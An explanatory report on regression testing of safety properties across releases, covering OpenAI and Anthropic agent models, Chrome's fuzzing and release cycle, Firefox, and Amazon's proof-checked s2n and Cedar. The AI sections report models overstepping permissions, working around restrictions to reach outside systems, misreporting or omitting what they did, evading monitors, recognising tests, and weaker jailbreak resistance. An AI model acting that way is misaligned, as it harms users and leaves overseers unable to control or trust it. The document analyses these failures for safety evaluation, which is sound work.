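OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it stayed within its authorised scope better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour.

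OpenAI planned to release a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in ChatGPT and Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters story. The model was better at finishing difficult tasks without human help, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, told The Wall Street Journal that it had regressed in two areas. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. It also did poorly at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", pushing ahead without asking the user for permission and at times reaching for outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

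OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Exceeding permissions and misreporting actions are worse together than apart, because the user can often undo the damage if the agent reports it accurately, but may never look for it if the agent misreports what it did.

Users had faulty versions of Safari, OpenSSH and Docker for years before anyone noticed the loss. Here the vendor found the loss in time by comparing the new version with the old one on the property itself. A model is harder to repair, however. Miller could restore OpenSSH's safeguard by putting two lines back, but no line in a model makes it ask before acting, so the vendor has to train it further, which can change other behaviour.

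### GPT-6.2: better at one limit, worse at reporting

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two models, released in November, took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same on most other alignment tests.

An agent that doesn't report an obstacle breaks no isolation or permission property, but it makes both kinds of property harder to rely on. For example, if the sandbox blocks a download that a project's tests need, and the agent finishes the code without mentioning it, the user is left thinking that the tests ran.

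OpenAI addressed this regression in the model by changing the tool, adding instructions to Codex that substantially reduce these omissions. The instructions protect Codex users, but developers who build other agent tools on the models through OpenAI's API would have to write and test their own. A later model might also follow the same instructions less closely, so tests of the repair have to run on the combination of model and tool that users will get.

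OpenAI also found that the new models were less resistant than their predecessors to jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training. In September, it had described checking for such regressions by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier testing periods on GPT-6 Astra. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the models' safety documentation, OpenAI partly made up for the loss by adjusting what the new models refuse.

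OpenAI therefore withheld one model that had regressed and released others that had regressed in different ways. Both decisions can be right, because pushing ahead without permission is more dangerous than failing to mention a missing file in a summary. But OpenAI had to weigh one property against another, and users may weigh them differently. Somebody who reads every change an agent makes can tolerate omissions more easily than somebody who lets agents work overnight.

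Users who want to judge for themselves need results for each property and each model, and new models arrive often. OpenAI published safety results for new or updated models at least four times in the 75 days from 3 September to 17 November. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published 19 days apart, both include tests called "Respecting Warnings" and "Respecting Auto-Review". Users can follow a property from model to model through such repeated tests if the contents of the tests stay the same. Testing takes time, and OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk* that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

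### Claude and the restrictions it worked around

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes Claude models running commands on other organisations' servers, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and bypassing limits in their own web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

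In *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's findings, Park (2026) explains that most of the cases fit a pattern Anthropic calls "persistence", in which the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping when it could not finish a task as given. The cases described in detail came from ordinary work such as web searches, scientific analysis and filling in forms, so they are relevant even to people who never ask an agent to do security work.

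Anthropic thinks clearer tasks might have prevented some of the failures, for example by naming the permitted actions and the limits on network use. But it accepts that people give agents ambiguous tasks every day. A vendor that tests only carefully worded tasks will therefore get better results than its users do.

Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring measures. Unlike the previous limit, this one did not depend on Claude's behaviour, but it made web research harder to test. Such tests are difficult to imitate offline, and Anthropic can compare its scores with other models' scores only if it runs the tests in the same way.

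### What 1,000 clean runs show

Testing whether a folder is read-only normally gives the same result each time, but a model can respond differently to the same request on every run. According to Park, this is why Anthropic runs each evaluation task hundreds to thousands of times. The runs give only an estimate of how often the model breaks a limit, so a model that passes every one could still break the limit later.

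Suppose a vendor makes 1,000 independent runs and sees no violation. If the model breaks the limit at a rate *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^1000. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A test of 1,000 runs with no violations can't rule out a violation rate of about 3 in 1,000. If each run tests one action, that rate would produce about 3,000 violations in a million actions. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test can't establish that.

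After *n* clean runs, meaning runs without a violation, the upper bound on the violation rate is roughly 3/*n*, so showing that a model breaks a limit less than once in a million runs takes about three million clean runs. A test with 54,000 tasks, the size of OpenAI's Codex simulation, could rule out rates above about 1 in 18,000 if it found no violations.

Serious failures can be very rare. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic found three such cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 transcripts would contain no such case about 98 percent of the time. The search also missed some transcripts, and Anthropic later found a fourth case among them. It then scanned about 481 million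 transcripts and found no others as serious.

A rate of four incidents in 481 million transcripts is misleadingly low. All four happened in evaluations from one outside partner, where a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the internet, and Claude had no comparable opportunity in most of the other transcripts. Clean test runs can mislead in the same way, because 1,000 repetitions of one task are good evidence about that task but don't show much about others.

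Regressions are harder still to detect, because the vendor has to compare two uncertain rates. Suppose the old model breaks a limit once in 1,000 runs on average and the new one twice. If the vendor runs each model 1,000 times, the new model will break the limit no more often than the old one in about 39 percent of comparisons. The vendor needs about 23,500 runs of each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference with a standard statistical test.

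Even when an agent rarely violates its limits, a long session can have a substantial chance of including a violation. At 3 violations per 1,000 actions, a session of 200 actions has a 45 percent chance of containing at least one, assuming each action carries the same independent risk.

### Tests that differ from real use

All these calculations assume that test runs resemble real use. OpenAI accepts that they never fully will, and it found the problems with its long-running model only through limited internal use. It turned those failures into new tests and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use. This is good evidence for building tests from real incidents, although it comes from one company's account of its own models.

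Replaying an incident has limits too. OpenAI tested its new safeguards in a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved, but warned that the model would not necessarily attempt the same thing again. If a replay produces no violation, it may be because the safeguards worked or because the model did not attempt the misbehavior. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in a simulated copy of one of its incidents, which is the closest equivalent to rerunning an old regression test on a new version.

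Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave better as a result. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra, so Mowshowitz argues that similar scores may hide a decline. Extra runs do not help, because a model that recognises the test will recognise it each time. Real systems can also be mistaken for a test. In the Anthropic incidents, Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but it was reaching real systems.

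User reports are a partial check. Ten days after the release, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) described mostly negative feedback and called "mission creep" common. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding of fewer improper actions in workplace tests. But annoyed users are more likely to comment, and Mowshowitz gives no rate to compare with the test results.

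### Limits in code and limits in behaviour

The statistics are a strong reason to put the most important limits in code. If an agent must never publish to a company's website, withholding the website's password is a better guarantee than a model's record of obeying the instruction 1,000 times, and it still holds when the model changes. Similarly, OpenAI trains its own models without internet access and automatically stops the work if monitoring detects that a model has got online, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

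Limits enforced in code also have flaws, as the record of Claude Code and Codex shows, and a more capable model is more likely to find them. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Astra as able, with the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A vendor that runs such a model in a sandbox with an undiscovered flaw is still relying partly on the model not to look for that flaw.

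Code also can't express every limit that users care about. It can block a folder, but it has no way of knowing which changes a user would consider part of the task. Most requests combine something code can enforce with something it can't:

| What the user wants | What code can enforce | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the results private | No connection except to approved sites | Not posting them publicly on an approved site |
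| Fix only this bug | Other folders are read-only | Leaving unrelated code in the same file alone |
| Ask before doing anything drastic | Approval for listed commands | Recognising a drastic step that isn't on the list |
| Report what went wrong | A record of every blocked or failed command | Explaining how the failure affects the result |

Stricter rules can reduce what falls in the last column, but they also interrupt more harmless work and handle sequences of actions poorly. OpenAI describes a session in which each step could look acceptable although the user would not have approved the outcome. In response, it added a monitor that reviews the whole session and can pause it for the user to inspect. In the replays, the monitor and other new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.

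Such a monitor can enforce limits that a fixed rule can't, but it sometimes makes mistakes, so its guarantee is also statistical. It can also become less effective when the model changes. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade its internal monitors when asked to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, and GPT-6.2 Astra was better in some tests at evading monitors of its written reasoning. The September results came largely from tests that told the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of its ability to do so, not its tendency.

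OpenAI calls alignment its "primary lever" against misbehaviour, which is reasonable for limits that only the model can observe but doesn't justify leaving the other limits to the model. For example, GPT-6.2 failed to mention obstacles that the agent tool already tracks, namely which commands it blocked and which returned an error. The tool could show the user that list at the end of each session, whatever the model wrote in its summary.

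## Chrome's testing and its move to two-week releases

Google has kept enforced limits intact across frequent releases for far longer than the makers of agent tools have. Its browser, Chrome, runs code from every website a person visits, and Google has released a new version every two weeks since September 2026.

Chrome runs that code in a sandbox. According to *Sandbox*, a design document from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, the sandbox aims to give "hard guarantees" about what code can do, whatever its input. The designers assume that an attacker already controls the process that displays a web page. On Windows, that process starts with almost no rights and gets nearly everything it needs from the main browser process, called the broker. The broker checks requests against a policy that nobody can change while the page's process is running. (In early versions of Codex, by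 contrast, the model could move the boundary with each command.) The page's process also checks the policy before sending a request, but Chrome uses that check only to save time, not for security. Because the sandbox relies on Windows, a bug in Windows can defeat it, as can antivirus software that loads its own code into Chrome's processes.

### From six weeks to two

Google released a new version of Chrome every six weeks until 2021, when it switched to every four weeks, according to Android Authority. In 2023 Google added weekly security updates between versions. It also began sending each version to a small share of users before the main release, a stage called early stable. In March 2026, Mason and Ravichandran announced in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* that Google would shorten the interval to two weeks, starting with Chrome 153 on 8 September. Organisations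 that need more time can use Extended Stable, which gets a new version every eight weeks.

The announcement gave dates for Chrome 153 under both schedules. The table converts them into days after branching, when developers split the new version off from the main code and stop adding features to it.

| Stage | Four-week schedule | Two-week schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Branch | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| First beta | Day 2 | Day 2 |
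| Stable cut (Google builds the release candidate) | Day 15 | Day 8 |
| Early stable | Day 16 | Day 9 |
| Stable release | Day 29 | Day 22 |

Google saved all of the time by shortening the period between the first beta and the stable cut from 13 days to 6. That stage relies on volunteer testers. Early stable, which relies on ordinary users, still lasts 13 days.

### How a change reaches users

Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle* still gives the timings of the four-week schedule, but it describes the same stages:

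1. A developer submits a change to main, the shared copy of the code. Automated tests run before the change goes in.
2. The change appears in the next Canary build, which Google makes daily, and then in Dev, a test version that changes less often.
3. Google picks one day's Canary build as the branch for the next version. Unfinished features have to wait for the version after that.
4. The branch goes to Beta users, who get a new build each week. From this point, developers need approval to copy a repair from main to the branch, under Chromium's rules for merging.
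5. Google sends a release candidate to a small percentage of Stable users. By then, developers must have fixed every problem marked as blocking the release.
6. The version goes to the remaining Stable users in stages, usually over one to two weeks, so that Google can deal with early problems before they reach everyone.

In the last stage, Google releases two builds that are identical except for their version numbers, to get better statistics. People who update promptly may differ from people who don't, so comparing two groups that have both just updated is presumably fairer than comparing the new version with the old one.

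On the two-week schedule, some users will receive one version just before the next comes out. Google scheduled the early stable release of Chrome 154 for 9 September, one day after the main release of Chrome 153. The pattern continued in November, when Google's *Chrome Releases* (2026) listed a Stable update for desktop on the 3rd and an early stable update on the 4th. Staff therefore have to start watching the next version while still investigating problems in the current one.

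Google also keeps changing a version after ordinary users have started to test it. It announced build 153.0.8010.12 as the early stable version of Chrome 153 in August, but released build 153.0.8010.36 in September. Any late changes had been in use for less than 13 days at release.

A staged release reveals only failures that users notice or that show up in crash reports. If a new version let web pages read private files, Chrome would keep working normally for everyone in the early group. Google therefore depends on tests in the earlier stages to protect Chrome's isolation properties. But developers sometimes disable a test, often because it fails unpredictably, and then nothing checks what it protected. An older edition of Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle* required developers to deal with all of a version's disabled tests before the first beta. The current list of conditions for branching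 doesn't include this rule, though it may still exist elsewhere.

### Finding the change that caused a regression

Suppose a page worked in one version of Chrome but crashes in the next, and developers made 4,000 changes in between. To find the cause, they can test a build that includes only the first 2,000 changes. If the page crashes, one of those changes is at fault, and if not, the fault is in the rest. They then split the remaining changes in half and test again, repeating this until one change is left. This method, called bisection, takes about log₂(4,000), or 12, tests.

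Bisection requires a test that fails reliably. For memory errors, Google gets many such tests from fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs and checks for crashes and other faults. *Reducing Time-To-Fix For Fuzzer Bugs* (Abreu, Ivančić and colleagues, 2021) describes Google's process. A developer writes a fuzz target, a short function that passes generated data to the code under test. The fuzzer records which parts of the program each input reaches, keeps any input that reaches new code, and uses it to generate more. The program runs in a special build that reports memory errors, including ones that would otherwise have no visible effect.

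Chromium advises developers to fuzz any code that handles input from untrusted sources such as the web. According to Chromium's *libFuzzer and ClusterFuzz Integration*, the developers' fuzz targets run continuously on ClusterFuzz, Google's system for fuzzing on many machines at once, which collects new builds once a day. Because fuzzing is partly random, continued runs may find a flaw in code where earlier runs found none.

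Chromium's *Security Sheriff ClusterFuzz instructions* explain that ClusterFuzz can take an input that causes a crash and identify the range of changes in which the regression appeared. Google built a service for its internal software that narrows the range to a single change where possible. It shows developers that the input crashes the program with that change but not the version just before it. This is a good control because it rules out inputs that would have crashed both.

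ClusterFuzz then reruns the input every day on the latest build. Once the crash stops, ClusterFuzz marks the bug as fixed and gives the range of changes that contains the repair, according to Google's *Fixing a bug*. If a developer closes a report while the input still causes a crash, ClusterFuzz reopens it. A daily check like this would have helped Apple, Docker and OpenSSH, but only if it had continued after the repair. Google's documentation describes reruns only until ClusterFuzz detects the fix, so a team that wants to know if a later version loses the repair should also add the input to its permanent tests.

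Developers fixed bugs in Google's own code 2.23 times faster on average when the report named the responsible change. Abreu and colleagues compared reports that had a bisection result with reports that didn't, so some of the speedup may be because bugs with a clear origin are easier to fix. But developers could already run a bisection themselves, and the researchers think automating it made the difference.

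Bisection finds the first change that causes a crash, which is not always the change at fault. In Safari's case, it would have identified the December 2016 commit that removed the counted reference, not the October commit that had made removing it dangerous. Google also stopped reporting bisection results for inputs that run too slowly or use too much memory. In those cases, the identified change might have added only the last few percent of the running time or memory use.

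Timing flaws are also a problem because ClusterFuzz gives low priority to crashes that it can't reproduce reliably. If such a crash happens often enough, ClusterFuzz files a report anyway, but closes the report if the crash doesn't recur for two weeks. A rare timing flaw like the one in OpenSSH could therefore look fixed even though nobody has fixed it.

Most fuzzing also detects only crashes and similar errors, so it would probably miss a flaw like one fixed in Chrome 152, which Google describes as "Incorrect authorization in Sandbox". Some of Google's fuzz targets use differential testing, which can catch wrong outputs as well as crashes.

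### Google's case for speed

Mason and Ravichandran argued in *Fresher features, faster fixes* (September 2026) that smaller versions make regressions faster to isolate. The gain is tiny when developers have a reliable test, since halving the number of changes from 4,000 to 2,000 saves only one step of a bisection. It is larger when they have only complaints that something broke, because someone has to read through the list of changes, and a list half as long takes about half the time.

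They also argue that faster releases shorten the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users receiving it. Chromium's developers normally add a fix first to the main branch, where anyone can read it. Google may keep the bug report private until most users have the update, but a skilled attacker can often work out the flaw from the fix.

The schedules allow a rough estimate of the improvement. Suppose a developer adds a repair to main at a random time and nobody copies it to an existing branch. On the four-week schedule, the repair waits 14 days on average for the next branch and another 29 for the release, or 43 days in total. On the two-week schedule, the total is 7 + 22 = 29 days, which is about a third less but still gives attackers about a month to exploit the flaw.

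Urgent fixes benefit less from the two-week schedule because they have gone out in weekly updates since 2023. But most fixes arrive with a new version, which supports Google's argument. One weekly update for Chrome 149 had 33 fixes, according to Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), and Google counted 27 in one for Chrome 150. The first releases of those two versions had 429 and 433.

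Shorter schedules also leave less time for fuzzing before release. If fuzzers take 30 days on average to find a flaw, and their chance of finding it is the same every day, they have a 76 percent chance of finding it within 43 days but only a 62 percent chance within 29 days. Abreu and colleagues report that fuzzers often find bugs days or months after a developer introduced them, and in extreme cases years after. Google is in effect accepting that more flaws will reach users in exchange for repairing them sooner. This is reasonable for a browser that updates itself, provided that Google finds the flaws before attackers do.

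### Hundreds of repairs in one version

Google was already fixing many security issues per release before it changed the schedule. Chrome 149 had 429 security fixes, according to NE Herald's *Chrome 149 rolls out, Google patches 429 security issues in major update*. Chrome 150 had 433, according to a copy of Google's announcement in CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2026/VULN720* (2026), a notice from the security team of the French research network. Google then listed 370 for an update to Chrome 151, 327 for Chrome 152, and 230 for Chrome 153, the first version on the new schedule. The count for Chrome 153 is the smallest of the five, but that version came out only about two weeks after Chrome 152, so the number of fixes per week rose.

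Mason and Ravichandran attribute the growing volume to AI tools that search for flaws and to reports from the community. The lists are consistent with this but don't prove it. Google reported all 20 critical flaws in Chrome 150 but didn't name the tools it used. The same list credits one flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine to OpenAI Codex Security, and the list for Chrome 151 credits another to a researcher working with it. Fourteen of the 20 critical flaws were use-after-free errors, the type that returned in Safari.

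The count may be higher because people are finding more of the flaws that were already there, not because Chrome has become less safe. One flaw that Google repaired in Chrome 151 had been on record since August 2021. But every repair can also break something, as bug fixes often did at Mozilla. If 1 percent of the repairs in Chrome 150 introduced a new fault, repairs alone would have added four faults to that version.

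The release schedule is not always the main source of delay, either. An outside researcher reported a critical flaw in Chrome's graphics code on 27 March 2026, and the fix is listed under Chrome 152, which came out in August. Waiting for a branch and a release would normally take at most eight of the weeks in those five months. The rest of the time presumably went to confirming the flaw and writing, reviewing and testing the fix, which a faster release schedule would not speed up.

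The lists can change after publication. Digital Citizen's *Chrome 150 Fixes 382 Security Flaws Including 15 Critical Vulnerabilities* gives lower numbers than CERT-Renater's copy of the list for the same release. Five of the 20 critical flaws in the copy have CVE numbers from a separate, later block, and the other 15 match Digital Citizen's count, so Google probably added entries after first publishing the list. An administrator who read it on the first day and decided that the update could wait would not have known about five critical flaws.

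### Software that has to keep up

Other companies build on Chrome's code or write services that must work with it. BlogGeek.me's *Chrome moves to a 2 week release cycle* estimates that nearly 30 browsers use Chromium, as do desktop programs such as Slack and the code editor VS Code. Its author, Tsahi Levent-Levi, warns companies that use WebRTC, the browser technology for video calls, that their testing window "just got cut in half". He advises such companies and sells them a newsletter about changes to WebRTC.

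The time between the first beta and the main release fell by only about a quarter, from 27 days to 20. But a company that finds a problem in the beta now has 6 days instead of 13 to report it and get a fix in before the stable cut. Chromium warns that changes made after the cut may miss the release.

Levent-Levi describes a case from spring 2026, when Google changed how Chrome's WebRTC code sends feedback during a call. Both the old and new behaviour followed the standard, but several services depended on the old one and broke. Engineers at Amazon Chime caught the problem in beta, while others noticed it only after the change reached Stable. Chrome was still on its four-week schedule, but the longer beta didn't help companies that weren't testing it. Levent-Levi suggests testing against Canary, which gives more warning but also more false alarms, because some faults in a daily build will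 be gone before release.

Extended Stable gives organisations more time but is less secure. Google copies important fixes to it every two weeks instead of weekly. According to Chromium, some complex or risky fixes, and larger features that improve security, may never reach it. Extended Stable can therefore lack a fix because Google decided it was too difficult to copy, whereas Docker's missing fix was an oversight. Mason and Ravichandran recommend the two-week version for most business users. Starry Hope reports that Google's own Chromebooks, however, have so far received only every other version, with Chrome 154 arriving on 9 October, 17 days after its scheduled desktop release.

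### What happened when Firefox sped up

Mozilla made a bigger change in 2011, when it moved Firefox from roughly one major version a year to one every six weeks. In *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2012) compared the last two versions on the old schedule with the first five on the new one. They found no significant difference in the number of crashes per day, or in the number of bugs reported after release once they adjusted for the length of each cycle. But the versions on the new schedule ran for less time before crashing.

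Firefox developers took a median of 6 days to fix a bug in versions on the faster release schedule, compared with 16 days in older versions. However, they fixed a smaller share of the bugs reported during testing. Users also switched to new versions sooner. Firefox 4, released on the old schedule, took nine weeks to account for half of all crash reports, while Firefox 7 took four.

The improvement in repair time is probably smaller than it looks. The first version on the faster release schedule came out in June 2011 and the data ended that December, so any bug in these versions that took a year to fix would be missing from the data on fixed bugs. The study also covered only bugs linked to crashes, which excludes most permission-check failures.

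*Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) compared the security of Firefox's rapid releases with that of a slow edition Mozilla maintained for organisations, which received security repairs but no new features for about a year. Each rapid version added an average of 290,000 lines of code, while each update to the slow edition added about 4,700. Despite this difference, the rapid versions had only 45 more known flaws than the slow edition over the same period, 465 compared with 420. All 420 flaws in the slow edition also affected the rapid versions, so about 90 percent of the rapid versions' known flaws were in older, shared code.

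Clark and colleagues suggest that each new version gets a "honeymoon" before attackers find its flaws, because they need time to learn unfamiliar code. The blog post *Rapid releases and security* gives another reason why speed might help. With a release every six weeks, Firefox's developers felt less pressure to rush unfinished features in before a deadline, and security reviews could happen earlier instead of piling up in one month.

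The data are less reassuring than the conclusion that rapid releases did no harm. Mozilla disclosed an average of 22 flaws every six weeks before the change and 30 afterwards, although the numbers varied widely. The researchers point out that most of these flaws were in old code, but people had also had the least time to find flaws in the newest code. Fewer than half of the flaws introduced in rapid versions were found while the version that introduced them was still current. A honeymoon may only postpone discovery, and the flaw remains in later versions until somebody removes it.

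Firefox's "rapid" schedule was also slow by today's standards. New code spent six weeks in development, then six being stabilised and six in beta, so it had 12 weeks of testing after development. Chrome's code now has 22 days between branching and release. Neither study can show whether its results hold for a process about a quarter as long.

The honeymoon also depends on how quickly attackers can learn new code, and both studies predate AI tools that search for flaws. If such tools can examine a new version within days, frequent changes offer much less protection than they did in 2013. Google's lists can't show how much protection remains, because they give the date each flaw was reported but not the version that introduced it.

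## Amazon's s2n and Cedar: rechecking properties on every change

Amazon uses machine-checked proofs to verify s2n, a library that encrypts network connections, and Cedar, a language for permission rules. It reruns the proofs as the software changes. Such proofs can cover all possible inputs, whereas Chrome's fuzzers can only test a sample.

### What a proof covers and what it assumes

A machine-checked proof starts with a precise statement about a program, such as "every request that matches a forbid rule is denied". A person or a tool then writes a series of logical steps, and a program called a proof checker confirms that each step follows from the ones before it.

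Testing can't cover every input the way a proof can. A function that takes a 32-byte key has 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77, so a computer that had tested a billion keys a second since the universe began would have covered only a tiny fraction of them. A proof treats the key as an unknown, as in algebra, so its conclusion holds for every key.

The conclusion still depends on assumptions. The statement has to express what people want. The mathematical description of the program has to match the program users run, including any changes the compiler makes. Any component assumed to work in the proof has to work, and the checker must not accept an invalid proof.

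The proof checker is usually the least of these worries. Amazon writes Cedar's proofs in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains that people need to trust only Lean's small core. They can also compare results from other checkers. In Lean's *Test "cedar"*, a public comparison of proof checkers, at least six separate programs accept the whole Cedar formalization, the fastest in about ten seconds.

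The other assumptions need more attention. AWS publishes a list of caveats for its cryptography proofs. One is that AWS verified some arithmetic code against a different specification from the one in the main proof, so the overall result holds only if the code satisfies both specifications.

A proof completed once is evidence about one version of the code, just like a test result. Rerunning it in continuous integration (CI) after each edit checks the new version. The rerun covers all inputs to the new code, whereas a regression test repeats the old inputs. But the proof covers only the functions in its statement. In the invented agent tool, a proof about the original file-writing function would also have passed on version 2, because the new export feature never called that function.

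### s2n: proofs that run alongside the tests

Amazon introduced s2n, now called s2n-tls, in June 2015. Galois, the company that worked with Amazon on the proofs, describes s2n in its blog post *Part one* as a deliberately simple implementation of TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. *Formally Verifying Industry Cryptography* (2022), an account of Galois's approach, recommends proofs for the parts of a system where they will have the most impact. For s2n, the team began with a random number generator and HMAC, which attaches a tag to a message so that the receiver can detect tampering. The team later added proofs of the handshake, in which two computers agree on how to encrypt their connection.

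For a key K, a message M and a hash function H, the definition of HMAC is:

HMAC(K, M) = H((K ⊕ opad) ‖ H((K ⊕ ipad) ‖ M))

Here ⊕ flips the bits of one string wherever the other has a 1, ‖ joins two strings, and opad and ipad are constants.

The team built the proof in layers that change at different speeds. The top layer is the claim that nobody without the key can tell HMAC's output from random bits. The next layer is the definition of HMAC, whose official version changed only once between 2002 and 2018. The bottom layer is the C code, which changes much more often. People proved the upper layers partly by hand, and they rerun those proofs only if the definition changes. For the C code, a tool called SAW turns the code into a logical formula, and an automatic solver checks that the formula always gives the same result as the specification. Developers can therefore rewrite the inside of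 a function without touching the proof, as long as the result stays the same. Changes to a function's parameters or stored data are more likely to break the proof.

SAW can check only fixed sizes. The CI run covered six hash functions, three key sizes and six message sizes, or 108 combinations, and took about ten minutes. TLS messages can be up to 16 kilobytes long, and checking every size would have been too slow on each change. The team chose sizes that exercise every branch of the code. Checking these sizes gives much stronger assurance than testing a few messages, but it falls short of a complete proof. The proof also assumed that the hash functions were correct.

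From November 2016, the proofs ran on every proposed change. In about the first year they ran 956 times, though many of those runs involved changes to other parts of s2n. The proofs needed three repairs, each ready before reviewers had finished with the change. The original proofs took much more work, about three months each for HMAC and the random number generator and eight months for the handshake, including some time extending the tools. The handshake proof also exposed a bug, which the developers promptly fixed.

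To guard against proofs that pass for the wrong reason, the team wrote a set of realistic mistakes, including the old handshake bug. The test system inserts each one into s2n and checks that the proof fails.

### A clean-up that broke a proof

Dodds, Launchbury and Magill wrote in *Formal Methods at Scale* that because s2n's proofs rerun on every change, "incorrect code cannot enter production". That is true only if the proofs cover the code and a failed proof stops the release.

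In early 2025, s2n's developers moved all of its hashing to a newer OpenSSL interface. lrstewart's issue report, *EVP hashing broken the HMAC SAW proof*, says this broke the HMAC proof, which depended on the exact layout of OpenSSL's older data structures. The report suggests either updating the proof or dropping s2n's own version of HMAC.

The project released the change with the proof still broken. The package history of openSUSE (2025), a Linux distribution, lists the change under version 1.5.13, along with two changes numbered higher than lrstewart's report. GitHub numbers reports and changes in one sequence, so lrstewart had reported the problem before the release. The report was still open in April 2025. The package history lists 11 new versions between 3 February and 11 July, about one every two weeks, so several more releases went out in the meantime.

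s2n also came to rely more heavily on this HMAC code. On 28 February, lrstewart (2025), in *refactor*, removed two alternatives that s2n had used for deriving keys when it ran in a mode for US government cryptography standards. That left s2n's own HMAC as the only option in that part of the code. The commit also edited a comment, replacing "formally verified HMAC" with "custom HMAC implementation", which was at least honest about the change.

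Nothing suggests that the HMAC code became wrong, but the project lost its evidence that the code was right, as happens when a team disables a failing test. The project's issue template includes a question about whether a change might break the proofs and lists several parts of the code to watch, but hashing isn't one of them. A November 2025 copy of the s2n-tls test overview lists a SAW proof for HMAC, so either the team had repaired the proof by then or the overview was out of date. A user who wants to rely on the proof would need to check the CI results for a particular release.

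s2n has other proofs too. s2n's *CBMC Proof Infrastructure* describes proofs of memory safety that CI checks on every pull request, which is GitHub's term for a proposed change.

Amazon has a stricter rule for AWS-LC, its general-purpose cryptography library. Every change must pass all of the library's proofs before it is merged (AWS, 2024). The full run takes 30 minutes. In 2023, developers repaired proofs about 16 times across 616 pull requests, or once for every 39. According to a project description archived in May 2026, the checks still run on every change, though they cover only certain algorithms on certain processors.

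That leaves plenty of code without proofs. AISLE, a security company, used an AI tool to examine both libraries and reported 13 issues, eight in AWS-LC and five in s2n-tls. Two of them received CVEs in 2026. Such issues can exist alongside valid proofs because they can be in unverified functions or break properties that nobody stated.

### Cedar: a short model beside the production code

An application that uses Cedar asks its engine whether a certain user may perform a certain action on a certain item, and the engine answers "allow" or "deny". Amazon wrote the production engine in Rust, a mainstream programming language. Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain that tools for proving things about Rust code directly were too limited. Writing the whole engine in Lean would have made it harder to debug and to find developers for. Amazon instead combined proofs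 with random testing:

1. Developers write a short model of the engine in Lean. The model is also a program, so it can answer requests.
2. They prove properties of the model.
3. A generator creates millions of random rules, data sets and requests and sends each to both the model and the Rust code. Any difference in the answers counts as a bug.
4. For parts without a model, such as the parser that reads the text of a rule, developers test properties of the Rust code directly. If the program prints a rule and reads it back, for example, the result should be the same rule.

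The model can be short because it does not have to be fast or produce helpful error messages. The models of the decision code and the validator, which checks rules for type errors before anyone uses them, have about 1,400 lines, compared with about 11,600 in the Rust code. Lean checks all the proofs and compiles the models in about three minutes.

Let P be the set of permit rules that match a request and F the set of forbid rules that match it. The model's decision is:

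allow if F is empty and P is not empty; otherwise deny

Disselkoen and colleagues proved that the engine denies a request if any forbid rule matches, even when a permit rule also matches, and that it denies a request if no permit rule matches. They also proved that the order of the rules doesn't affect the decision, that the engine can safely skip rules irrelevant to a request, that rules accepted by the validator never cause type errors, and that every function finishes.

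Random tests run every day on the supported versions of Cedar, for six hours per property. Developers also save a small set of useful inputs from each version and rerun them in CI, which catches some mistakes before the daily run. Cedar (2023), a proposal to change the project's proof language, describes a process in which the proofs and differential tests must also pass before each release.

### One permit rule and one forbid rule

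Suppose an agent tool uses Cedar with two rules. The permit rule lets the agent edit any file in the project, and the forbid rule stops it from editing files in a group named "secret". A developer tries to speed up Cedar's Rust code by making it return "allow" as soon as it finds a matching permit rule.

| File | Permit rule matches | Forbid rule matches | Model | Edited Rust code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
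| In the project, not secret | Yes | No | Allow | Allow |
| In the project, secret | Yes | Yes | Deny | Allow |
| Elsewhere, not secret | No | No | Deny | Deny |
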